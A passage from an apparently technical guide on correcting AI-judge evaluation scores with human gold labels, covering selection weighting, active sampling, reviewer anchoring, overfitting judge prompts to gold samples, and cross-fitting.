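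The method works because an output's residual enters the sum with probability π and is multiplied by 1/π when it does. Its average weight is therefore 1 for any π above zero, provided π is recorded correctly.

Balanced samples are a common source of this error. Lee and colleagues propose a way to shorten the Rogan–Gladen interval by adaptively choosing how many truly acceptable outputs to use for estimating sensitivity and how many truly unacceptable ones to use for specificity. An output's true label is unknown until someone checks it, so an evaluator may use the judge's label instead and check 200 passes and 200 fails. Without weights, Rogan–Gladen then gives 0.75. The difference estimator gives 0.66, the same as the raw score, because wrong passes and wrong fails are almost equally common in such a sample. Both estimates look plausible, so the evaluator has no sign of the error, unlike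 with the earlier, impossible estimate of 1.25.

Weighting removes the bias, but it doesn't recover the precision lost through a poor selection. The weighted estimate from the 320 fails and 80 passes has a 95% margin of about ± 0.058. Conditional calibration with 400 random labels would have a margin of ± 0.038, and about 170 random labels would give the same margin as the selected 400. The judge is wrong on about 18% of its passes and 18% of its fails, so neither group needs oversampling. The best split of 400 checks is about 265 passes and 135 fails, almost exactly what a random draw would produce.

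The weights can make a large difference in real data. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, studied AI models that recommend films, toys and local businesses, and used an AI judge to decide whether each recommended item existed in the catalogue. To test the judge, Ravikumar sampled 205 of 1,200 recommendations from groups defined by the judge's verdict, and obtained human labels for 201. In the labelled sample, 64.2% of the items existed. After reweighting to the original 1,200, the figure was 78.9%, which was 2.5 points from the judge's own figure.

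An evaluator who hasn't kept the selection probabilities cannot use them to weight the checked outputs so that they represent the full dataset. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) used an AI judge to measure how often models admit to being AI when told to act as, for example, a neurosurgeon. A person labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The script that chose them aimed for equal numbers of predicted disclosures and non-disclosures within each professional role, but the saved files aren't enough to work out each response's chance of selection. Diep therefore reports 95.5% agreement between the judge and the person on those responses, and says that this is not an estimate of the judge's accuracy across the whole dataset.

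Diep also tried a Rogan–Gladen correction with the same pair of error rates for every role, to see how much judge errors might matter. The judge had found disclosure in 3.8% of the neurosurgeon's first answers, and the corrected figure was −5.9%. Diep takes this as a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit that role and keeps the uncorrected rates as the main results. The way answers were selected for checking probably contributed to the negative figure, because where disclosures are rare, sampling as many predicted disclosures as non-disclosures makes false alarms look much more common than they are.

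Having too few labelled examples can also produce impossible values. Ravikumar had only three labelled film recommendations that were missing from the catalogue, and a Rogan–Gladen correction based on them gave negative rates for three of the four models.

### Checking uncertain outputs on purpose

Selection can also improve precision. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, propose checking the outputs on which a model is most likely to be wrong and relying on its predictions elsewhere. They use the weighted difference estimator above, so the estimate is unbiased for any π above zero. With the same π for every output, the method reduces to ordinary PPI. The choice of π affects only the variance, which is

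variance = (1/N) × [variance of Z + average of (Z − Ẑ)² × (1/π − 1)].

The last term is zero wherever the judge is right, so checks on those outputs add nothing to precision. Where the judge is wrong, a small π makes the term large. The evaluator has to predict which outputs the judge got wrong, for instance from the judge's stated confidence. In their experiments, Zrnic and Candès saved over 80% of the labels that a classical analysis without a model would need.

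In the introductory version, π is proportional to the expected size of the error. That suits graded scores, but with pass-or-fail labels the expected size is the chance of a mistake. By the variance formula, π should then be proportional to the square root of that chance, which spreads the checks more evenly across outputs.

Suppose the judge marks 4,000 of the 10,000 outputs as "unsure". It is wrong on 1,620 of those and on 180 of the other 6,000, which makes 1,800 mistakes, as before. The table shows the formula's margins for 400 checks. The last column assumes the mark is unrelated to the judge's mistakes, so that the judge is wrong on 18% of both groups.

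| Rule for choosing 400 checks | Sure / unsure outputs checked | Margin if the mark is informative | Margin if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every output | 240 / 160 | ± 0.042 | ± 0.042 |
| Proportional to the expected error rate | 40 / 360 | ± 0.042 | ± 0.081 |
| Proportional to its square root | 116 / 284 | ± 0.035 | ± 0.051 |
| Halfway between the first and third rules | 178 / 222 | ± 0.037 | ± 0.044 |

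When the mark is informative, 400 checks chosen by the square-root rule give an estimate as precise as about 560 random checks would, but when it is uninformative the estimate is less precise than under random sampling, though still unbiased. The mixed rule keeps most of the gain and loses little if the mark is useless. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) addresses the same weakness, noting that poor uncertainty scores lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals, and that a model's uncertainty is hard to measure.

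Very small values of π can also make confidence intervals too narrow. If an output has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked, a judge's mistake on it counts 1,000 times when it is checked. Most samples will contain no such mistake, so the residuals used to calculate the interval's width will understate the uncertainty. The formal guarantee holds for large samples and may not apply to a few hundred checks.

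Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, found both the gain and this problem when estimating how many dollars in grants to US universities went to research. The study covered 121,070 short grant descriptions and replayed different review strategies on 651 that already had human labels. The most realistic strategy used some checks to find where the machine labels were likely to be wrong, then directed the rest there. With 100 human labels in total, its typical error was 42% lower than that of sampling in proportion to grant dollars.

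The gain depended on how the strategy predicted those errors. It almost disappeared under one setting of the prediction model, and when the predictions were uncalibrated, targeted selection did worse than sampling by dollars. When some selection probabilities were close to zero, the intervals contained the true total too rarely. Setting a minimum probability for every description improved the intervals' coverage and reduced, but did not eliminate, the harm from poor predictions.

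Pinterest uses a similar design every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Existing safety models give each item a risk score, and an item's chance of selection grows with its views and its score. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero, and items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. An AI judge then labels the selected items, and the estimate weights each one according to its selection probability. Across three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high with the risk score as with sampling by views alone.

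When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score progressively less informative in simulations, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, but the confidence interval widened by 27% and then by 63%. Relying too heavily on the score also widened the interval, which was 2.9 times as wide with the score raised to the fourth power as with the plain score.

Dobi and colleagues have people check a random subset of each day's selected items, so the same selection probabilities apply to the human labels. They do this because the judge may make more mistakes on high-risk or widely viewed content, in which case a validation set collected for convenience would give the wrong error rates.

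### When nobody checks some of the outputs

Some teams review only the outputs that the judge fails. In the running example, they would learn that about 18% of the 3,400 fails, or about 600 outputs, are acceptable, but they would learn nothing about the 6,600 passes. Without further assumptions, they can conclude only that θ lies between 600/10,000 = 0.06, if none of the passes are acceptable, and 7,200/10,000 = 0.72, if all of them are. The gap between these *worst-case bounds* is 0.66, the share of outputs that the judge passed and nobody checked. Labelling all 3,400 fails would not narrow it.

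Some formulas still return a number. The difference estimator gives 0.66 + 0.18 = 0.84, which is above the highest possible value. The Rogan–Gladen estimate requires dividing by zero, because a sample with no passes gives a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of one. Conditional calibration can't produce an estimate because it needs the share of acceptable outputs among passes, which the sample doesn't provide. Weighting also fails because 1/π is infinite for passes.

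If we assume that outputs the judge passed are acceptable at least as often as those it failed, the range for θ narrows a little, to between 0.18 and 0.72. Checking 20 randomly chosen passes in addition to 320 fails helps much more, because it gives an ordinary estimate with a margin of about ± 0.11.

The same gap appears when people review only the cases where two automatic labels disagree. This finds mistakes efficiently but misses any that both labels share. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of 21 AI judge configurations to vote on the labels of 12,726 synthetic product listings. Each label recorded whether a stated attribute, such as a colour, matched the product text. An expert settled the 1,416 cases where the panel's majority disagreed with the original label, and the other 11,310 labels were accepted without human review.

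The expert's decisions showed that 946 labels were wrong, which suggests an accuracy of 92.6%. This is the highest possible accuracy, because it counts every label the panel agreed with as correct. If all of those labels were wrong, the accuracy would be 3.7%.

Scarinci and colleagues closed the gap with an audit of 400 of the agreed cases. They drew 100 where all the judges had agreed with one another and 300 where they had not. The expert overturned none of the first group and 12 of the second, or 4.0%. Split votes made up three quarters of the audit but only 59% of the agreed cases, so the weighted error rate among agreed cases is 0.41 × 0% + 0.59 × 4.0% = 2.4%. For all the original labels, it is

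0.889 × 2.4% + 0.111 × 66.8% = 9.5%.

The accuracy of the original labels was therefore 90.5%, about two points below the first figure. The expert's corrections raised it to an estimated 97.9%. The weights were essential because pooling the 1,816 checked cases without them would have given an error rate of 53%.

Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, used the same approach to choose a judge for a study of compressed financial language models. Two AI judges, DeepSeek and Claude, marked 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One researcher labelled all 252, plus 252 of the answers on which the judges agreed, without seeing either verdict. Disagreements made up half of the labelled set but only 8.4% of the 3,000 answers. After weighting to correct for this, DeepSeek matched the human labels on 91.4% of answers and Claude on 90.0%. Without weights, DeepSeek's figure would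 have been about 77%, because it matched the human on only three in five of the disagreements.

People can also miss mistakes in the outputs they do check. In an early round of Ravikumar's study, the annotator decided whether a recommended item existed by looking through a short list of catalogue entries produced by the automatic matcher under test. If the matcher missed the right entry, the annotator couldn't see it either, so none of the matcher's misses counted as errors. Its measured recall, the share of existing items that it found, was exactly 1.0 on the catalogue where it made the most mistakes. Ravikumar discarded those labels and built the lists from a broader search.

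### Hunches and complaints

Reviewers often choose outputs because something about them looks wrong, and users complain about answers they think are bad, so in both cases the labels are missing not at random.

Suppose reviewers check the judge's fails at random. Among its passes they follow their instincts, and are three times as likely to pick an unacceptable output as an acceptable one. Then 60% of the checked passes are acceptable, instead of 82%. After weighting by the judge's label, the estimate is

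0.66 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.18 = 0.46.

This estimate is 0.14 below the truth, while the raw score was only 0.06 above it. The difference estimator, conditional calibration and Rogan–Gladen all give 0.46 with these weights, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimate is right. Nobody could detect the problem from the data, because random checks of a judge whose passes really were 60% acceptable would produce the same labels. Unweighted Rogan–Gladen would still be valid only if reviewers favoured unacceptable outputs equally among passes and fails, which is label shift. A sensitivity analysis can show how the estimate changes with the assumed strength of the reviewers' preference, but not how strong that preference was.

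Dropping the judge and averaging the human labels doesn't help either, as Song and colleagues found in an experiment with house prices at 46,418 locations. They made locations with prices above a cutoff 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a label, and set the cutoff at the 60th or 80th percentile. They then estimated how price relates to income, night-time lights and road length.

The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger, while moving the cutoff had no consistent effect. Some estimates matched the true value, which Song and colleagues attributed to coincidence. Selection also biases a simple average of the human labels. If reviewers in the running example were twice as likely to pick unacceptable outputs as acceptable ones, the average human label would be 0.43. If they were ten times as likely, it would be 0.13.

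Selection can also make the judge look more accurate than it is. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort patients' messages into four levels of urgency. To get 40 clear examples for prompts, they picked messages that the model had labelled with high confidence and that people then confirmed as clear cases. Cohen's κ between the model's labels and the final human labels was 0.86 on those 40 messages, and people changed 15% of the model's labels. On the main evaluation set of 300 messages, κ was 0.35 and people changed 38%.

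Zhou and Li expected this difference and used the 40 messages only as examples. An evaluator who treated them as a gold sample would find less than half of the model's errors. Recording the model's confidence would correct for only part of the selection, because human judgment about what counts as a clear case also affected which messages were chosen.

A team can still use outputs that it found through complaints. Suppose users complained about 200 of the 10,000 outputs. The team can stop adding to that list, check every output on it, and then draw a random sample from the other 9,800. The complaint outputs are certain to be checked (π = 1), so they represent only themselves, which is 2% of the total. The random sample represents the other 98%. This works because the team knows which outputs drew complaints, even though it doesn't know why users complained about those and not others. If it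 checks only some of the outputs on the list, it has to choose them at random too.

### Reviewers who see the judge's verdict

Even a random sample gives a biased correction if reviewers lean towards the judge's answer. Suppose the labelling form shows the judge's verdict, and reviewers accept it in a third of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. In the random gold sample of 200, they then report 16 wrong passes instead of 24, and 8 wrong fails instead of 12. The mean residual shrinks from −0.06 to −0.04, and all three estimators give 0.62 instead of 0.60.

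The results also look more precise, because fewer disagreements mean less variation in the residuals. The difference estimator's margin of error falls from ± 0.059 to ± 0.049, and the judge's apparent accuracy rises from 82% to 88%. Weighting can't fix this, because the problem is in the labels, not the choice of outputs.

This effect is harder to measure than to prevent. Ravikumar's labelling form showed the judge's verdict, so Ravikumar relabelled 59 items with the verdict hidden and reproduced 94.9% of the original labels. But the second form also listed some different catalogue entries, and all three changed labels involved those entries. The check had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. Ravikumar concludes that the two sets of labels agree closely, but that the verdict may still have influenced the originals.

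The SynthAVE audit offers a similar comparison. The first expert saw the panel's majority label and recorded whether it was right. A second expert labelled the same 400 cases without seeing the majority label or the first expert's answers, and the two agreed on 395. This suggests that seeing the panel's label had little influence on the first expert, at least for a fairly objective task and two people with similar expertise. But the audit covered only cases where the panel agreed with the original label, and the first expert judged that label wrong in just 12 of them. Copying the panel's label causes errors only where the label is wrong, so a sample with so few wrong labels could hardly show the effect.

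## Tuning the judge without overfitting the gold sample

A random gold sample with careful labels can still give a biased correction if the team has also used those labels to tune the judge. Teams have good reason to tune it, since *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of AI text annotation, reports that on some tasks the best prompt beats the average prompt by five percentage points or more. But the gold labels are often the only human labels available, so teams use them both to tune the judge and to measure its errors. Arawjo notes that AI judge systems rarely separate the labels used to align the judge from the labels used to validate it.

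### How gold labels leak into the judge

Gold labels can influence the judge in four common ways.

- *Choosing among prompts.* The team tries several prompts on the gold sample and keeps the one that agrees best with people, or edits one prompt until agreement stops rising. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe building judges of AI news answers this way. They rerun the judge on expert-labelled examples after every change, then test the finished judge on separate labels.
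- *Setting a threshold.* A judge that gives scores needs a cut-off for passing. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, tested a judge of AI-written code on 85 tasks. With a cut-off chosen on other data, its chance-corrected agreement with the true outcomes was 0.33. With the best cut-off for those same 85 tasks, it was 0.42.
- *Using gold items as prompt examples.* The prompt shows the judge some outputs with their correct labels. When the judge later scores those outputs, it can copy the answers.
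- *Fine-tuning.* Further training adjusts the judge's internal weights to reproduce the gold labels, and a flexible model can come close to memorizing them.

Measuring a judge's errors on gold items that also appear in its prompt can make the correction too small. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a team that kept the two sets separate. An automatic optimizer drew prompt examples from 20 of the team's 30 labelled samples, and the team tested the judge on the other 10, where its agreement with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Suppose instead that a team with the running example's judge put 20 of its 30 gold items in the prompt and measured errors on all 30. If the judge copied the 20 answers, it could make errors only on the other 10. The correction would then be a third of its proper size, −0.02 instead of −0.06, and the corrected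 score would be 0.64.

Dropping the prompt examples from the gold sample avoids bias only if the team chose them without looking at the judge's mistakes. In the random gold sample of 200, the judge made 24 wrong passes and 12 wrong fails. If the team puts 12 of the wrong passes in the prompt and drops them from the sample, 12 of each remain and the mean residual is zero. That figure is wrong unless the examples eliminated the judge's leniency on other outputs. It is safer to set aside a random part of the sample first and choose examples only from that part.

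### Why the correction falls short

A prompt can do well on the gold sample because it is a better prompt or because it happens to suit those particular items. The second advantage does not carry over to the target outputs, so the residual measured on the gold sample is too small.

Suppose a team compares 20 judge prompts on 100 gold items. Each prompt wrongly passes 10% of outputs and makes no other mistakes, and we assume the 20 error counts are independent. On average, the prompt with the fewest errors wrongly passes only 4.8 of the 100 items. If the team picks that prompt and estimates its error rate from the same items, it subtracts an average of 4.8 points from the judge's score instead of 10, so the corrected score is on average 5.2 points too high.

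The usual 95% interval contains the true value only about 31% of the time. It is centred on the wrong value and too narrow, because its centre and width both depend on the reduced number of errors. Ten errors in 100 items give a margin of ± 0.059, but five give only ± 0.043.

Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren stress that it can occur even without model training, when researchers compare several fixed prompts on the same labels and keep the best.

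For K prompts and n gold items, the expected error from selection is at most about

σ√(2 ln K / n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the residual on a single output. In the example σ is 0.3, so the bound is 7.3 points. Trying more prompts raises it slowly, to 10.4 points for 400 prompts. Quadrupling the gold sample halves it. With 400 gold items, the actual error in the example falls from 5.2 to about 2.7 points, but the interval narrows too, so it still misses the true value about half the time.

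Selecting among real prompts usually causes less bias than selecting among prompts with independent errors, because real prompts share many mistakes. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of 0.75, the selection effect is about half as large. Neighbouring thresholds share even more mistakes because they give the same label to nearly every output, so setting a threshold on the gold sample usually biases the corrected score less than choosing among many separately written prompts.

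The formula also assumes that the team wrote all K prompts before seeing any results. If each edit responds to the previous score, K has to include every prompt the team might have written had the scores been different. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues count these possibilities by the amount of information the analyst receives (*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, 2015). If a team learns only whether each of 20 edits helped, there are 2²⁰ possible sequences of answers, or about a million. Using that number for K raises the bound from 7.3 to 15.8 points. This is a worst case, but a team that reads the judge's mistakes and writes rules to fix them learns much more than whether each edit helped.

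The size of the bias also depends on how the team picks the winning prompt. For example, a team might test 20 prompts on a gold sample of 200, with the running example's error rates and again with independent errors. If the team picks the prompt with the fewest mistakes, both wrong passes and wrong fails look rarer than they are. The two effects partly cancel, so the corrected score is only one or two points too high. If the team instead picks the prompt whose average is closest to the human average, it selects directly for a small measured correction. That correction shrinks from −0.06 to about −0.01, which leaves the corrected score at about 0.65, almost the same as the raw 0.66.

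Choosing a judge for its accuracy doesn't remove the need for a correction. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared combinations of models and prompts by their F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy. Picking the combination with the best F1 did not reduce bias in the final results and sometimes seemed to increase it.

### The double-dipping experiment

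Song and colleagues measured the effect of including the gold labels in the prediction model's training data. They reused the house-price regression from their selective-labelling experiment, this time with a machine-learning model that predicted prices from income, night-time lights, road length and one simulated variable.

Every run used 1,000 labelled locations as the gold sample. In the clean version, the model trained on 23,000, 4,600 or 1,000 other locations. In the double-dipping version, it also trained on the gold sample. Song and colleagues ran each version 200 times and counted how often the 90% confidence intervals contained the true value. The table gives the results for PPI++.

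| Quantity estimated | Double-dipping, 23,000 other labels | Double-dipping, 4,600 others | Double-dipping, 1,000 others | Clean, 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 91.5% | 72.5% | 47.0% | 88.0% |
| Income | 91.5% | 83.0% | 51.0% | 89.0% |
| Night-time lights | 92.0% | 70.0% | 54.0% | 88.5% |
| Road length | 93.0% | 92.5% | 88.0% | 95.0% |

The damage grew with the gold sample's share of the training data. At 4%, there was no visible harm. At 50%, coverage fell to about half for three of the four quantities, and the intervals were only about a third as wide as the clean ones. The fourth quantity, road length, was largely unaffected, so a good result for one quantity does not show that the others are safe.

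PPI++ gave no protection against double-dipping. Its coverage was identical to that of plain PPI, and its intervals had almost the same width. This is probably because PPI++ uses the gold sample to choose how much weight to give the predictions. The overfitted predictions appear very accurate on that sample, so they get almost full weight.

This experiment most closely resembles fine-tuning a judge on the gold labels. Choosing among a few prompts gives the judge far less opportunity to memorize individual labels, so the coverage figures are not estimates for prompt selection.

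### When developers tune the evaluated system

Developers may also use the gold items to improve the system whose outputs the judge scores. For example, they may rewrite a chatbot's instructions until it handles the gold prompts well. The human labels on its answers are still correct, and the judge may never have seen them, but the chatbot performs better on the gold prompts than on others.

Suppose 70% of the system's answers to the gold prompts are acceptable, but only 60% of the target outputs are. If the judge's error rates are the same in both sets, this is label shift, and Rogan–Gladen still gives the correct 0.60. The difference estimator gives 0.64, because its bias is 0.4 times the 0.10 gap. The average of the human labels alone is 0.70, which is off by the full gap. None of these estimators is reliable if tuning has also changed the kinds of mistakes in the answers. The remedy is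 to build the gold sample from prompts that the developers did not use.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect on maths and law questions with known answers. They used two automatic methods to search for better prompts for eleven open-weight models. When they used the same questions both to pick the winning prompt and to report its score, that score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a common reference, depending on the subject and search method.

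Only part of that gap is overfitting. The reference gives nearly equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist, so even a genuinely better prompt scores above it. Zhang and colleagues also picked the winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging over ten random splits. Those scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the scores from reused questions. This difference is a rough upper limit on the overfitting, because picking a prompt using half as many questions also tends to find a slightly worse one.

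The paper's method, SIREN, builds on these repeated splits. It first freezes the shortlist, then uses one part of each split to weight the prompts and the other part to score them. The weights change smoothly with the scores, which matters when prompts are almost tied. In a simulation of near-ties, the coverage of 95% intervals fell as low as 89.8% when they were based on picking a single winner, but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with smooth weights. SIREN's guarantee applies only if the search never used the questions in the evaluation pool.

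A more serious problem arises when developers build the judge into the system. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used Umbrela, an AI judge of relevance, to reorder the results of search systems from a 2024 research competition. Human labels confirmed that this improved the results, but by much less than Umbrela's labels indicated. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by Umbrela's labels and 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The two sets of labels disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the share for the original systems.

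Gold labels collected before such a change would not reveal the problem, because the earlier outputs were not optimized to score well with the judge. People need to label outputs from the changed system.

### Separate labels for tuning and correction

The simplest remedy is to divide the labels before anyone looks at them. Fang and colleagues recommend three parts:

| Part | Share of labels | Use |
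|---|---|---|
| Explore | 10–20% | Read the judge's mistakes and revise prompts freely |
| Select | 40–60% | Compare a fixed list of prompts and pick one |
| Evaluate | 20–30% | Measure the chosen prompt's errors once |

After the comparison in the Select part, the prompts must stay fixed. If the team edits them again because of a disappointing result in the Evaluate part, that part's labels have become tuning data, and the next judge must be evaluated on new ones. Fang and colleagues also advise setting a target level of agreement in advance, which gives the team a reason to stop.

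These shares are designed for finding a good prompt and reporting its agreement with people, so they leave few labels for correcting an average score. In the running example, a quarter of the gold sample is 50 labels, which gives the difference estimator a margin of ± 0.117, compared with ± 0.059 for all 200. A team that mainly wants a corrected score could tune on 60 labels and keep 140 for the correction, for a margin of ± 0.070.

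Even with that split, tuning helps only if it improves the judge enough to make up for the labels it uses. The judge in the running example is wrong on 18% of outputs. If the team tunes it on 60 of the 200 labels, its error rate has to fall to about 12.5% for the remaining 140 to give an interval as narrow as the original judge gives with all 200. If a few prompt edits are unlikely to remove almost a third of the judge's mistakes, the team gets a better estimate by leaving the judge alone.

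Tuning labels don't need to be representative. Tuning on an unrepresentative set may produce a worse judge, but it cannot bias the correction if the team measures the judge's errors on a separate random sample. The team can therefore tune on old complaints, public benchmark labels and curated hard cases, and save every randomly drawn label for the correction.

Shahidi and colleagues tuned judges on labels that software development produces anyway, such as whether a code change passed its tests. An AI model read the cases where the judge disagreed with these labels and rewrote the judge's prompt. The researchers used 127 tasks for training, 85 for choosing the final prompt and 85 for testing. Chance-corrected agreement on the test tasks rose from 0.36 to 0.60. With the original prompt, even the cut-off that worked best on the test tasks reached only 0.42. The improvement came on tasks that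 were not used to tune the new prompt, though only 13 of the 85 were failures.

The Evaluate part has to be large enough to be useful. Goldfarb and colleagues used about 230 labelled citations to tune a judge of source quality and about 150 others to test it. The drug-discovery team tested its judge on 10 samples. In the running example, 10 labels would give a margin of about ±0.26, so even a clean test of that size could not correct an average score.

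### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting allows a team to use every label for both tuning and correction, as long as no judge scores an item that helped to build it. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine this idea with the difference estimator. Their method, Cross-PPI, would work as follows with 200 gold labels:

1. Split the labels at random into ten groups, or *folds*, of 20.
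2. Build ten judges, each from the 180 labels outside one fold.
3. Have each judge score its own missing fold and all the target outputs.
4. Average the ten judges' scores on the target outputs, then add the mean residual over all 200 gold items, using for each item the judge that never saw it.

With Ẑ⁽ʲ⁾ for the label from judge j, the estimate is

mean over the ten judges of [mean of Ẑ⁽ʲ⁾ on the target outputs] + mean of (Z − Ẑ⁽ʲ⁾) on the gold sample, with j the judge that did not see the item.

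Each judge is tuned on neither its held-out fold of the gold sample nor the target outputs. Its expected residual is therefore the same on both, so the estimate is unbiased.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on satellite images and a few hundred field labels to estimate how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. The method's intervals were shorter than those from the labels alone or from a single split into training and correction labels. They also varied less, because they did not depend on one arbitrary split.

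When Song and colleagues applied Cross-PPI to the house prices with only three weak predictors, its intervals were about as wide as those from the labels alone, and sometimes wider. Adding a strong predictor made them much narrower. Cross-PPI also requires ten judges to score all 10,000 outputs, which takes 100,000 judge calls instead of 10,000. The corrected score is then based on ten slightly different judges rather than a single prompt that the team can deploy.

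The method fails if the judge is tuned outside the folds. Suppose the team from the earlier example picks the best of its 20 prompts on all 100 gold items and then splits the items into ten folds. Every fold uses the same prompt, so the ten sets of residuals combine to the same mean as before, −0.048, and the corrected score is still 5.2 points too high. To avoid this, the team would have to choose the prompt again for each fold, comparing all 20 on 90 items and measuring the best one's errors on the other 10.

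Song and colleagues say that every step of building the model, including the choice of features and settings, should stay inside the training folds. An automatic prompt optimizer can meet this condition by starting over for each of the ten folds, but a person who edits prompts by hand will remember the mistakes they read in one fold when working on the next. A separate set of labels is therefore the practical choice for prompts written by people.

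### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Some methods let people consult the same test labels many times by limiting what they learn from each result. In Thresholdout, developed by Dwork and colleagues, the analyst can explore a training set freely but can use the test set, or *holdout*, only through an algorithm. When the analyst asks about a new model, the algorithm compares the model's results on the two sets. If the results are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the holdout result with random noise added. An analyst who is not overfitting therefore learns almost nothing about the holdout.

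In theory, the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the number of times the analyst overfits stays below roughly the square of that size. A team with 300 labels can't calculate a margin of error from these growth rates. Thresholdout also needs both a training set and a holdout, so a team with one small gold sample would still have to split it.

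*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents an algorithm for public leaderboards in machine-learning competitions. The algorithm announces a new score, rounded, only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so participants can't exploit small random changes. The worst-case error grows very slowly with the number of submissions k. Apart from small terms, it is proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n, where n is the number of holdout examples.

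The explicit bound in Blum and Hardt's theorem is far too loose for a typical gold sample. With 300 labels, 20 submissions and the most favourable margin setting, it guarantees with 95% probability only that the reported best score is within about 0.46 of the truth. Guaranteeing that it is within 0.05 would take about 240,000 labels. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the required number of labels grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so several people who each receive their own feedback would need even more.

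Simpler rules give better guarantees with a gold sample of only 300 labels. If a team writes all 20 prompts before seeing any scores, a standard inequality guarantees with 95% probability that all 20 error rates measured on those labels are within about 0.11 of their true values. Testing a single finished prompt on 150 fresh labels gives the same guarantee. These are worst-case figures, and ordinary confidence intervals are usually narrower.

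The Ladder's basic rule is still useful when a team uses tuning labels to choose prompts. If the team accepts an edit only when the improvement is clearly larger than chance would explain, it keeps fewer edits that only scored better by chance. The team still needs separate labels for the bias correction.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

Repeated testing often does less harm than it could in theory. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and found little overfitting to correct. The errors of Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard were mostly within the range expected from chance. In 2019, Recht and colleagues also found little overfitting from repeated use of the test set for the image benchmark ImageNet, and Roelofs and colleagues found the same for Kaggle competitions.

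Those results probably don't carry over to small gold samples, mainly because they come from much larger test sets. If researchers test 1,000 models, each right 75% of the time, on 50,000 images, the formula σ√(2 ln K / n) limits the selection error to 0.7 points. For 20 prompts with the running judge's error rates and 200 gold items, the limit is 7.3 points. The formula therefore predicts little overfitting on a huge test set, and finding little there is no evidence that 200 labels can be reused in the same way.

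Tuning a judge also reveals more about each item than entering a Kaggle contest, where participants see only a score, not the test labels. Prompt writers usually read the gold items, their labels and the judge's explanations, and can write a rule for a single awkward case. However, prompts for the same judge model tend to share mistakes, which limits overfitting in the same way that similarity between competing image classifiers does.

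Few studies have directly measured how much a judge prompt overfits the labels used to tune it. The clearest measurement comes from *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), which used AI judges to rate on a five-point scale whether generated sentences matched the facts supplied. The researchers labelled 540 sentences by hand, repeatedly revised a DeepSeek judge's prompt to match those labels, and then tested the judge on 108 other sentences. Its agreement with the hand labels, measured by weighted κ, fell from 0.555 on the tuning sentences to 0.350 on the new ones.

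Four other judge set-ups, based on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot, used the same prompt, and their κ changed by between −0.02 and +0.05, so the new sentences were not simply harder. Nobody had revised the prompt in response to those judges' mistakes. Kochelka and colleagues see DeepSeek's drop as a sign of overfitting and weak generalization. With only 108 labels, the size of the drop is uncertain. DeepSeek's rate of exact agreement fell from 54.8% to 48.1%, a difference of about seven sentences.

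The choice of judge also mattered for Kochelka and colleagues' conclusion about whether AI models describe false facts less faithfully than true ones. The estimated penalty for false facts was 0.177 points with DeepSeek as the judge and 0.049 with Kimi K3, the judge they finally chose. Overfitting may not explain the difference, since two judges can have different biases without any tuning. But DeepSeek had looked accurate on the tuning labels, where 81% of its scores were within one point of the human score.

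Shahidi and colleagues found no such drop in a smaller test. They used 27 code changes to choose a judge's prompt, then tested the judge on 17 new ones. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.51 on the new changes and 0.38 on both sets combined, so the judge did no worse on unseen cases. With only 17 cases, though, the test could easily have missed moderate overfitting.

Both studies measured agreement, which is a poor guide to the mean residual. A tuned judge's extra mistakes on new outputs may cancel out and leave the mean residual unchanged, or a small loss of agreement may consist entirely of extra wrong passes, which would shift it. To measure how far tuning has distorted a correction, an evaluator has to compare the mean residual on the tuning labels with the mean residual on labels not used for tuning.

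## Reusing gold labels to score or compare new models

Teams replace judges and models more often than they can pay for new human labels, so they reuse old labels. If only the judge changes, the evaluator can run the new judge on outputs that people have already labelled. If the model changes, nobody has labelled its outputs, so evaluators often correct its score with the judge's error rates on the old model's outputs. This correction works only if the judge has the same error rates on both models' outputs.

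### Running a new judge on labelled outputs

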